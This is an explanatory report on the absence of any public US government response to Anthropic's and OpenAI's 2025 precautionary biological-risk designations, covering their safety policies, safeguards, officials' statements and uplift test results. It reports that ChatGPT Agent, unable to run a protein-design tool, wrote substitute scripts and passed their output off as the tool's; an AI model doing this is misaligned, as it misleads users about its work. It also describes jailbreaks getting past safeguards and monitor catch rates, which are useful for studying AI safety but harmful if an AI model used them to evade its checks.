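# Why the US government did not respond publicly to Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological-risk designations in 2025

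## What Anthropic and OpenAI announced about biological risk in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that build large AI models, each added new protections to a product they were releasing because it might help people with little training make biological weapons. The products were Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code to carry out tasks, released on 17 July. Government testers had early access to both systems, but no statement by the White House or a federal agency responding to either company is known. Officials may have found the evidence weak, been content to let the companies regulate themselves, dealt with the matter in private, or had other priorities. How well each explanation fits depends on what the companies had told the public, and both had heavily qualified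 their claims.

### How a company safety policy works

Both companies acted under rules they had written themselves, which do not have the force of law. Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023, and it released Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was then eight days old. OpenAI acted under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026, and calls it a voluntary framework in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

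Both companies follow the same basic scheme. Each names a dangerous ability in advance and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would become a serious concern. It then tests new models for the ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company may release it only with matching safeguards, the measures that keep dangerous abilities from reaching users. A designation is a company's decision to treat a model as having reached, or possibly having reached, a threshold.

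Tests are often inconclusive, and Anthropic's policy required the company to make a positive case that a model was well below the threshold to keep it under ordinary protections, known as AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Staff had to map the likely routes to a weapon and test versions of the model without its safety training, since an attacker might steal the model or trick it. They also had to estimate how far scores might rise before the next round of tests. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then judged the case. If it failed, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and move up to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In a footnote, the company anticipated a long period in which it might be unable either to show that its models were close to the threshold or to rule out the danger.

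OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgment. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that serves as a warning sign. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, weighs the results with other evidence about the model and can ask for deeper study. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. Before release, a model at the High level, the lower of the framework's two thresholds, needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework's main text has no equivalent of Anthropic's act-as-though rule, but it commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

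### The two thresholds

Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI calls its threshold High capability, in its biological and chemical category. Both concern models that could help people with some scientific background but no expertise in weapons.

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High capability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with basic backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, such as an undergraduate degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
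| What help counts | Significant help in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons | Meaningful help that enables them to create known threats |
| Which weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Point of comparison | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |

The clearest difference is that Anthropic's definition covers a wider range of weapons. In April, OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons work without classified information. The two definitions are similar on biology. OpenAI's wording mentions only creating a threat, but the company's analysis of ChatGPT Agent also covered acquiring and deploying one.

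Both companies were trying to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as web search. Anthropic asked what an attacker with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialized expertise at the start could achieve with full access to the model. The fixed baseline year matters because almost any new model looks like a small improvement on the previous one, and a company that only compared successive models could make many small improvements without noticing how much they added up to.

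Neither threshold is a number, though. Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific cut-off and that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. It kept a confidential list of the abilities that would worry it, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The objection seems fair, and it also applies to Anthropic's word "significantly". Outsiders, including officials, could not have worked out from the published definitions alone whether a given model had crossed either threshold.

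### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates Anthropic's announcement to 22 May. Anthropic had released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2, but had noticed some improvement on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. After that launch, it decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

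When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had "not yet determined" whether the model actually required ASL-3, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. A longer technical report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), adds that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the tests and safeguards for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, calls applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic had ruled out any need for the still stricter ASL-4, and it reserved the right to relax the protections on Opus 4 if further study put the model below the ASL-3 threshold.

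These documents give two reasons for the decision. The weaker one is that Anthropic wanted to practice running the new protections before it had to, and it noted that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". The stronger one is that Anthropic could not make the case for leaving Opus 4 at ASL-2, so its own policy required the upgrade. This was not a finding that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic could not give the assurance about Opus 4 that it had been able to give about every earlier model.

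The ASL-3 protections are meant to prevent misuse and theft. The measures against misuse focus on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defenses. Anthropic reasoned that making a weapon is slow and prone to failure, so an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly, and a single leaked fact would matter little. The main defense is a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful material as it appears. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapon. Anthropic also monitored past conversations on a slower timescale, rewarded outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and had a procedure for closing gaps within days or weeks. Vetted customers doing legitimate scientific work could get exemptions.

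Anthropic listed more than 100 new controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could run elsewhere without any safeguards. For example, employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. The controls were meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and similar attackers. The revision of 14 May had excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 standard. The standard also did not cover state programs that single out Anthropic, and theft by a determined foreign government is arguably the part of the problem closest to Washington's own responsibilities.

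### OpenAI's warning and the High designation

On 18 June, a month before its designation, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level. It placed o3, a reasoning model already on release, below that level. The company conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and cannot firmly predict misuse. It would act anyway, because it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. Nolan's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (2025) covered the warning the next day and reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach the level. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk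 are imminent* (2025) included a remark that the safeguards would need "near perfection", and connected the warning with Anthropic's step in May.

The designation itself came on 17 July, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It explained that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of the threshold and that ChatGPT Agent was somewhat better. It reasoned that a series of gains, each of which might look minor, could carry a model across the threshold without an obvious leap in any one release.

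Basing a designation on a trend is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, but it makes the designation less persuasive because outsiders have no single result to examine. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) leaves the hedge out of its headline, although the article says only that the model might raise the risk.

OpenAI's safeguards broadly resembled Anthropic's. It trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, usable instructions on dual-use biology, meaning work that can serve medicine or an attack. A fast filter checked all of the agent's traffic for biological content and passed what it found to a slower reasoning model, which determined whether the user could see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, this second monitor caught about 84 percent of the material it should have stopped, and roughly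 a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to miss less harmful material. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for users to ban, and in extreme cases the company might notify law enforcement. Like Anthropic, OpenAI offered rewards for finding jailbreaks. It also had controls on the model's weights and planned to give vetted institutions a less restricted version.

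Both companies' designations were precautionary, because they switched on protections against a danger they had not established. Anthropic's written rule required protections when the company was in doubt, whereas OpenAI's leaders chose to apply them. On 7 August, OpenAI extended the precaution from its agent to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5 and a central part of the company's main product. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated OpenAI's earlier sentence about the lack of definitive evidence.

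### What the companies asked of government

Anthropic ended its announcement with a general promise to work with the AI industry, users and "partners in government and civil society" on better ways of guarding its models, but did not request a rule, inquiry or reply. OpenAI said in its system card that American and British government testers had received early access to prototypes, and asked nothing further of anyone in government. Semafor quoted the publication Transformer as saying that humanity was relying on the "good graces" of AI companies to avoid a serious biological risk.

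In its June warning, OpenAI had already called for deeper collaboration with government and announced a July biodefense summit for a select group of government researchers and nongovernmental organizations. It also wanted the public and private sectors to strengthen defenses outside AI models. It suggested stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, building on a recent executive order, as well as earlier detection of new pathogens and infrastructure better able to withstand a biological attack. The government could have acted on all of these suggestions without mentioning ChatGPT Agent.

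Anthropic's policy included one promise directly involving the US government, which was to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2. The policy does not name the entity, and such a notice does not require the recipient to act. The provisional designation of Opus 4 may not have triggered the promise, since Anthropic had not determined that the model required ASL-3, though the act-as-though rule suggests that it should have. The disclosure section of OpenAI's framework commits the company to publish its test results and, for a model beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards, but it does not commit the company to notify the government.

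Anthropic also said it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulatory action. A designation of Anthropic's own model would not trigger that appeal.

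## What federal officials said, and did not say, after the announcements

No public response from the White House or any federal agency to either designation has come to light for the period from 22 May to 31 December 2025. A public response here means an on-the-record statement or act that refers to a designation or is expressly based on one. A press release about the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 would count, as would an order to OpenAI citing the High designation of ChatGPT Agent. General remarks about AI and biological weapons, private briefings, and criticism of either company over other matters would not count.

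This finding is strongest for the White House science office and the Commerce Department, which led on AI policy and AI testing. It is more tentative for the Departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Energy and Defense, whose officials give so many speeches, briefings and interviews that one of them could have mentioned a designation without being noticed. A forceful response would have been harder to miss. In PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar described the White House's June 2026 action against a later Anthropic model as the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public.

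Officials did talk about AI and biology during those seven months, and some of what they said came within days of the companies' announcements.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

Twelve days after Anthropic released Opus 4, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute tested commercial AI models for the government and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency for measurement methods and technical standards. CAISI stayed within NIST. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as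 cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Lutnick did not mention Anthropic, Opus 4 or ASL-3. He said censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security" during the previous administration, and he presented the change as a break with it. CAISI would also represent the United States abroad against what the department called burdensome regulation of American technology.

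Lutnick may have used "demonstrable" to mean that testers can measure biosecurity risks, unlike vaguer harms. Or he may have meant that the government would attend to a risk once somebody had demonstrated it, in which case Opus 4 would not have qualified, since Anthropic had said openly that it had not established a need for the stronger protections. The wording favors the first reading, because he gave biosecurity as an example of a demonstrable risk. Even so, an official could have used that sentence to justify disregarding a precautionary designation.

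Opus 4 is unlikely to have prompted the statement. The institute had already tested models for biological and cyber abilities in 2024, so the list of risks was not new, and an agency reorganization normally takes longer than twelve days to prepare. A week later, NIST (2025) reported the change to CAISI in announcements for its outside advisory committee and again did not mention Anthropic's decision.

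### The AI Action Plan of 23 July

Six days after OpenAI's designation of ChatGPT Agent, the White House published the national AI strategy that President Trump had ordered in January. The strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Two passages at the end deal with the dangers the companies had described.

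The passage on testing begins by warning that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The White House included cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons among these risks. It reasoned that because American companies lead the field, the dangers in their models probably show what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI was therefore to evaluate the most advanced systems with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in such weapons. It was also to keep its tests up to date with help from national security agencies and research institutions, and federal agencies were to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

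When the White House said these risks lay in the near future, Anthropic had already been selling Opus 4 for two months without being able to rule them out. Officials had spent six months preparing the White House text, drawing on about 10,000 public comments, so OpenAI's designation probably came too late to affect it. Anthropic's came early enough for the drafters to cite as an example of the problem, but they chose not to or did not think of it.

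The biosecurity passage first describes "nearly limitless potential in biology", then warns that AI could open new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens. Most of its recommendations concern companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. A careful supplier checks both the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that do this well, and it wanted enforcement instead of voluntary promises. It also asked its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to bring government and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The remaining recommendation repeats, word for word, the one about keeping AI evaluations up to date.

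In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins explained that the data sharing was meant to catch buyers who split a dangerous sequence into fragments, order them from different companies and assemble them later. No single supplier can currently see that pattern. She welcomed the plan's biosecurity provisions but wanted CAISI to concentrate on abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because dozens of expensive tests for lesser harms would be hard to sustain. She also wrote that large language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a weapon, whereas some specialized biological models could also make the worst weapons worse. The companies' designations concerned the increase in the number of people who could make a weapon.

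Screening DNA orders would catch some of those people whichever model, if any, had helped them. OpenAI had asked for stronger screening in June, but the plan's requirement was probably not a response to OpenAI. It follows an executive order that Trump signed on 5 May, before either designation, and Hopkins traces its funding condition back to President Biden's AI order of 2023. The administration has been slow to carry out the requirement. The May order called for a revised screening framework within 90 days, and in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether one existed.

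The plan also encourages CAISI to publish some evaluations but not others. *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces an instruction to CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations". The passage on weapons risks in American models contains no such instruction. The comparison is imperfect, because results about censorship are much safer to publish than results about pathogens. Still, the plan gave CAISI officials no encouragement in July 2025 to publish findings about Opus 4.

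The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official as saying, in August 2026, that the administration had been developing policy on AI and biological safety for over a year, "including in our AI Action Plan last summer". This is the closest thing to an official account of what the government did in the summer of 2025, and it mentions neither designation. The official also gave the plan more weight than Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had when he told a senator in September 2025 that it "isn't a policy document" but a set of recommended actions.

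### What Kratsios said when asked

Trump had told three officials, including Kratsios, to produce the plan. On 30 July, thirteen days after the release of ChatGPT Agent, Kratsios discussed the plan publicly at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. According to CSIS's transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), his host, the researcher Gregory Allen, asked which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks concerned the administration and how it meant to reduce them. No other White House official is known to have been asked about the subject so directly that year.

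Kratsios answered that the federal government had a "very important responsibility" to evaluate such risks, and that it needed the right experts at the Departments of Energy and Defense and in the intelligence agencies. He then spent as long explaining that evaluating these risks must not become "the dominant driving force" of AI policy, as he said it had been under Biden, whose administration he called "manically obsessed with existential risk". He said the subject was one important point in the plan, but "not front and center".

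He then explained that in a biological evaluation, experts question a model and try to draw out something dangerous. He said most people see only the conclusion that a model carries some biological risk and never ask how anyone reached it. Two American companies had published such conclusions in the previous ten weeks, but he did not mention them, though this would have been a natural moment to do so. Allen had not named them either, so the omission is less significant than a refusal to discuss them would have been.

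Kratsios also seemed to favor a smaller role for CAISI than the one in the Action Plan. Under the plan, CAISI leads the evaluation of advanced models. On stage, Kratsios said the expertise for weapons tests was in the national laboratories and described CAISI's core task as measurement science, or working out how to test models reliably. He said the method then in use was "literally having a biologist ask questions", and he doubted that it could grow into an international standard. That view would give him some reason not to endorse a company's test results, but he didn't apply it to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

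He had another opportunity on 10 September, before a Senate Commerce subcommittee. *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (Hendrix, 2025) contains a transcript of the hearing. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, noted that the plan made biosecurity a priority and asked how Kratsios would use a biopharmaceutical manufacturing institute in her state to meet its goals. He agreed that biosecurity was important and said that several agencies could already test language models for biosecurity problems. "More importantly", he continued, AI offered a "huge opportunity" for breakthroughs in the biosciences, and he talked about automated laboratories.

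None of the senators who asked about biosecurity or model testing at that hearing mentioned either designation. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, came closest when he promoted a bill on independent evaluation that would keep companies from "grading their own homework". Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who chaired a national commission on biotechnology, asked about automated laboratories and technical standards. A member of Congress may well have cited one of the designations in another hearing or in a letter, but that would not have been a response by the executive branch.

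### Statements in September and October

At the United Nations that September, Trump told foreign leaders that he wanted to prevent biological weapons disasters and described AI as a tool that could help, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. The companies had warned that AI might contribute to such disasters.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published on 25 September, reports that CAISI, the federal testing body, had worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to help both companies find security weaknesses in their systems. It describes CAISI's task under the Action Plan as protecting the private sector from AI security risks, "including malicious cyber actors". The statement does not mention biology, ASL-3 or High capability, although Lutnick had made biosecurity part of CAISI's work less than four months earlier.

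That doesn't mean CAISI had neglected biology, since an announcement about one project need not list the others. But CAISI publicized its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, so a rule against naming the two companies can't explain why its public statements left out the designations.

The White House also named Anthropic publicly, in less friendly terms. In October its AI adviser, David Sacks, posted on X accusing Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks was objecting to Anthropic's warnings about AI in general, nearly five months after the release of Opus 4, so his post does not count as a response to the designation. But it makes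 one innocent explanation for the silence less plausible, that officials avoided commenting publicly on individual companies and their safety claims.

### What government testers had published in late 2024

Whether the government's silence in 2025 was unusual depends on what it had done before. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published two joint reports on new American models. The first appeared on 19 November 2024 and covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the institutes had never before shared results of parallel testing. The second report appeared on 18 December and covered OpenAI's o1.

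The institutes had access to each model for a limited period before its release and gave their findings to the developer before the release. They ran separate but complementary tests. In some, the model answered questions with known answers. In others, it used software tools to work through a task, or a scientific expert examined its behavior as it operated. The institutes compared each model with earlier ones from the same two companies, which could reveal a jump in ability but not establish how dangerous any of the models was.

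The American institute published its biology results, but the British institute chose not to publish its own at the time. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model did about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, and in most cases significantly worse than human experts. When the American testers gave it bioinformatics tools, which are programs for analyzing biological data, its scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks the testers tried got past the model's safeguards.

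The results for o1 were similar. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 generally scored about as well on biology as the best earlier models, and that it improved when testers added the same kind of tools, particularly on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The two AISIs called the findings of both exercises preliminary because time and resources were limited.

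Federal testers published information about a model's biological abilities four weeks after its release in one case and thirteen days after in the other. No comparable federal report on Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent is known, although their makers had singled out both models for concern.

However, two reports a month apart are weak evidence that publication was the normal practice. They came from a young institute under an administration that wanted such tests, and neither responded to a designation, because Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at ASL-3 or High capability in biology. Their findings were also fairly reassuring. A government that reports that a model resembles its predecessors might hesitate to report that a model could help someone make a weapon, and the British decision to withhold biology results suggests that testers were already cautious about publishing them in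 2024.

### When silence is evidence

The lack of a public response does not favor any of the four explanations, because all four predict it. If officials found the companies' evidence weak, they had nothing to announce. If they were content with self-regulation, they could leave the matter to the companies, which had already added safeguards. If security agencies were dealing with the risk in private, they had reasons to keep quiet. And if nobody in government was paying attention, nobody would have written a statement.

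The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, first to the silence and then to the absence of a published test report. The revised probability of each explanation is its initial probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, divided by the sum of those products for all four explanations. **All the input probabilities are invented**, and the example assumes that the four explanations are mutually exclusive and that there are no others.

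| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of silence if true | Probability after silence | Chance of no test report, given silence | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 25% | 90% | 25.0% | 50% | 17.1% |
| Acceptance of self-governance | 25% | 80% | 22.2% | 70% | 21.3% |
| Handling in private channels | 25% | 95% | 26.4% | 90% | 32.6% |
| Neglect | 25% | 95% | 26.4% | 80% | 29.0% |

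For weak evidence, the first product is 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. The four products add up to 0.90, and 0.225 divided by 0.90 is 25 percent, so the probability of this explanation does not change. The probabilities of the others barely change. Acceptance of self-governance becomes slightly less likely because officials who approved of the companies' conduct might have praised it publicly, which would have had no downside for them and would have supported their case against regulation.

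The missing test report makes more difference, at least with these numbers. Officials who thought the danger slight could have published calming results, as the institutes had done in 2024, so the example gives them an even chance of publishing nothing. Agencies handling a real concern in private would seldom publish. These guesses are easy to dispute. If CAISI's new leadership had stopped publishing biology results for American models, whatever the results were, the chance of no report would be about the same in every row, and the last column would match the one for silence alone. That is quite possible, because the Action Plan encourages publishing only about Chinese models.

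Silence does count heavily against one possibility that is not in the table, that senior officials were alarmed and wanted the public to know. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such officials would have stayed silent 10 percent of the time, and that officials who thought the evidence weak would have stayed silent 90 percent of the time. The silence then divides the odds of the first explanation relative to the second by nine.

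An omission is also stronger evidence when an official has been asked about the subject. On an ordinary day in 2025, a White House official was almost certain not to mention Opus 4's safety level, whichever explanation is correct. On 30 July, however, Kratsios was asked directly about biological risk and had several minutes to answer. He said that government experts should test for these dangers and that the dangers should not dominate policy, but he did not call the companies' evidence weak or praise their safeguards. His answer fits private handling and low priority somewhat better than the alternatives.

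More than one of the explanations can be true, though the table is based on the assumption that only one is. For example, a scientist at CAISI might have tested Opus 4 carefully and found the results inconclusive while the White House gave the matter no thought.

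## Whether the evidence was too uncertain to call for a response

An official who read the two companies' system cards in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that they contained no definite finding to respond to. Both designations were precautionary, and each company had already switched on the protections that a firm finding would have required. Nobody had shown that a novice with either system could make anything dangerous in a laboratory. A public response might have alarmed people about a risk that further testing would rule out, or lent the government's authority to methods its own scientists had not checked.

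How far that argument goes depends on what the tests found and on how much they could have found.

### Anthropic's tests of Opus 4

The test closest to Anthropic's threshold was a trial of how well novices could plan an attack. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps.

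The control group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each assisted group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. The uplift for the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 times. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range. Every participant also made critical failures, with or without a model. Taken alone, these results could have given an official a reason not to respond.

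Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion because the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small. Anthropic put a margin of 13 percentage points on the averages of both the control group and the Opus 4 group, and the ratio is very sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been about 2.9 times, which is over the limit. However, Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, practical skill and persistence. It used a similar limit anyway to be conservative.

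Its other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's mark for concern | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3 ability, above 80% is positive evidence of it | 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts allowed |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the mark, as Sonnet 3.7 had been |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | Beat experts on 17 |
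| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |

The 83 percent score is the most worrying because it exceeds the threshold Anthropic had set for positive evidence. But it was the best of five attempts, and a novice might not know which answer to trust. Anthropic made the same point about another test, where it preferred the average score because an attacker could not check the answers. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than two earlier Claude models, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

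Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned Opus 4 over three days. They reported that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent

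The measured effect in OpenAI's test on novices was closer to zero. OpenAI first tried its method on experienced testers without backgrounds in biosafety, then had a vendor recruit contractors trained in scientific or technical fields other than biology. Each person took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They could use search engines for both quizzes and ChatGPT Agent for one of them.

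| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT Agent | Average score with ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect on people's ability to answer the questions. It measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. It designed the study to detect a *d* of 0.6, then tested whether the effect was larger than that and found no sign that it was on either quiz.

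A smaller effect could still matter, and the study could not determine whether there was one. The published averages and margins imply an effect size (*d*) of roughly 0.26 for abrin. Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 percentage points worse with the agent to about 15 points better, which is consistent with either no help or a fair amount of it.

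The bigger limitation is that participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards on, because OpenAI ran the quizzes to test those safeguards. If the filters blocked the most useful answers, similar scores would show that the filters worked, but would be weak evidence of what the underlying model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its trial, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

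Eight other testers, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, used a version of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. They found it roughly equal to the earlier model o3 on most tasks and better on those that required combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had deliberately picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison shows that the agent could do some things o3 could not, but it does not measure the general difference between them.

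The agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions, again chosen because o3 tended to fail them. It did worse than o3 on two other question sets, apparently because the product changed during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. When it could not run a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. But two virologists who questioned it for about ten hours found that it could locate obscure publications and handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request. They considered this a clearer path to harm.

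OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that an undergraduate would still lack practical skill and judgment. Some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings fit poorly with a designation that depends on help to novices, although the experts did warn about a resourceful, persistent novice.

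### Disputes over what the tests measure

Officials who wanted to discount these results could have found academic support. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends that policymakers seek realistic, well-controlled experiments and more precise accounts of how AI would increase the risk of physical harm. It advises against relying on assessments that "lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor".

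Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological testing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a report for the research organization Epoch AI. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Companies relied heavily on question sets that new models soon mastered, and the tests largely left out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg also complained that Anthropic had not published its rubric or explained why it set limits at 2.8 and 5 times the control group's result. The upper limit is strange because five times the control group's 25 percent is 125 percent, which no group could have reached if the maximum was 100 percent.

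Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. They reasoned that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little danger, while a high score is ambiguous. Opus 4's scores were too high to be reassuring, and better evidence would require harder and more expensive experiments.

Stein-Perlman (2025) thought the companies were too relaxed. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objected that developers published strong results without explaining why these indicated safety. OpenAI, for example, had kept o3 below the High level although the model matched or beat human experts on three of four biological tests. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's limits for the planning trial and the weapons questions "absurd", and argued that companies' tests often fail to bring out their models' full abilities.

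The two critiques of the companies' explanations have opposite implications for policy. Officials could wait for better tests if the current ones exaggerate the danger, but if the tests understate it, the companies may have released earlier models without needed protections.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), a general reply to skeptics, adds that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group, which makes it less reassuring that everyone made at least some. The company also described a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures. Claude gave no measurable help, but even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which made Anthropic doubt that practical skill is as great a barrier as many believe. It admitted that the pilot was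 not strong evidence either way and that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It was helping to pay for a larger trial.

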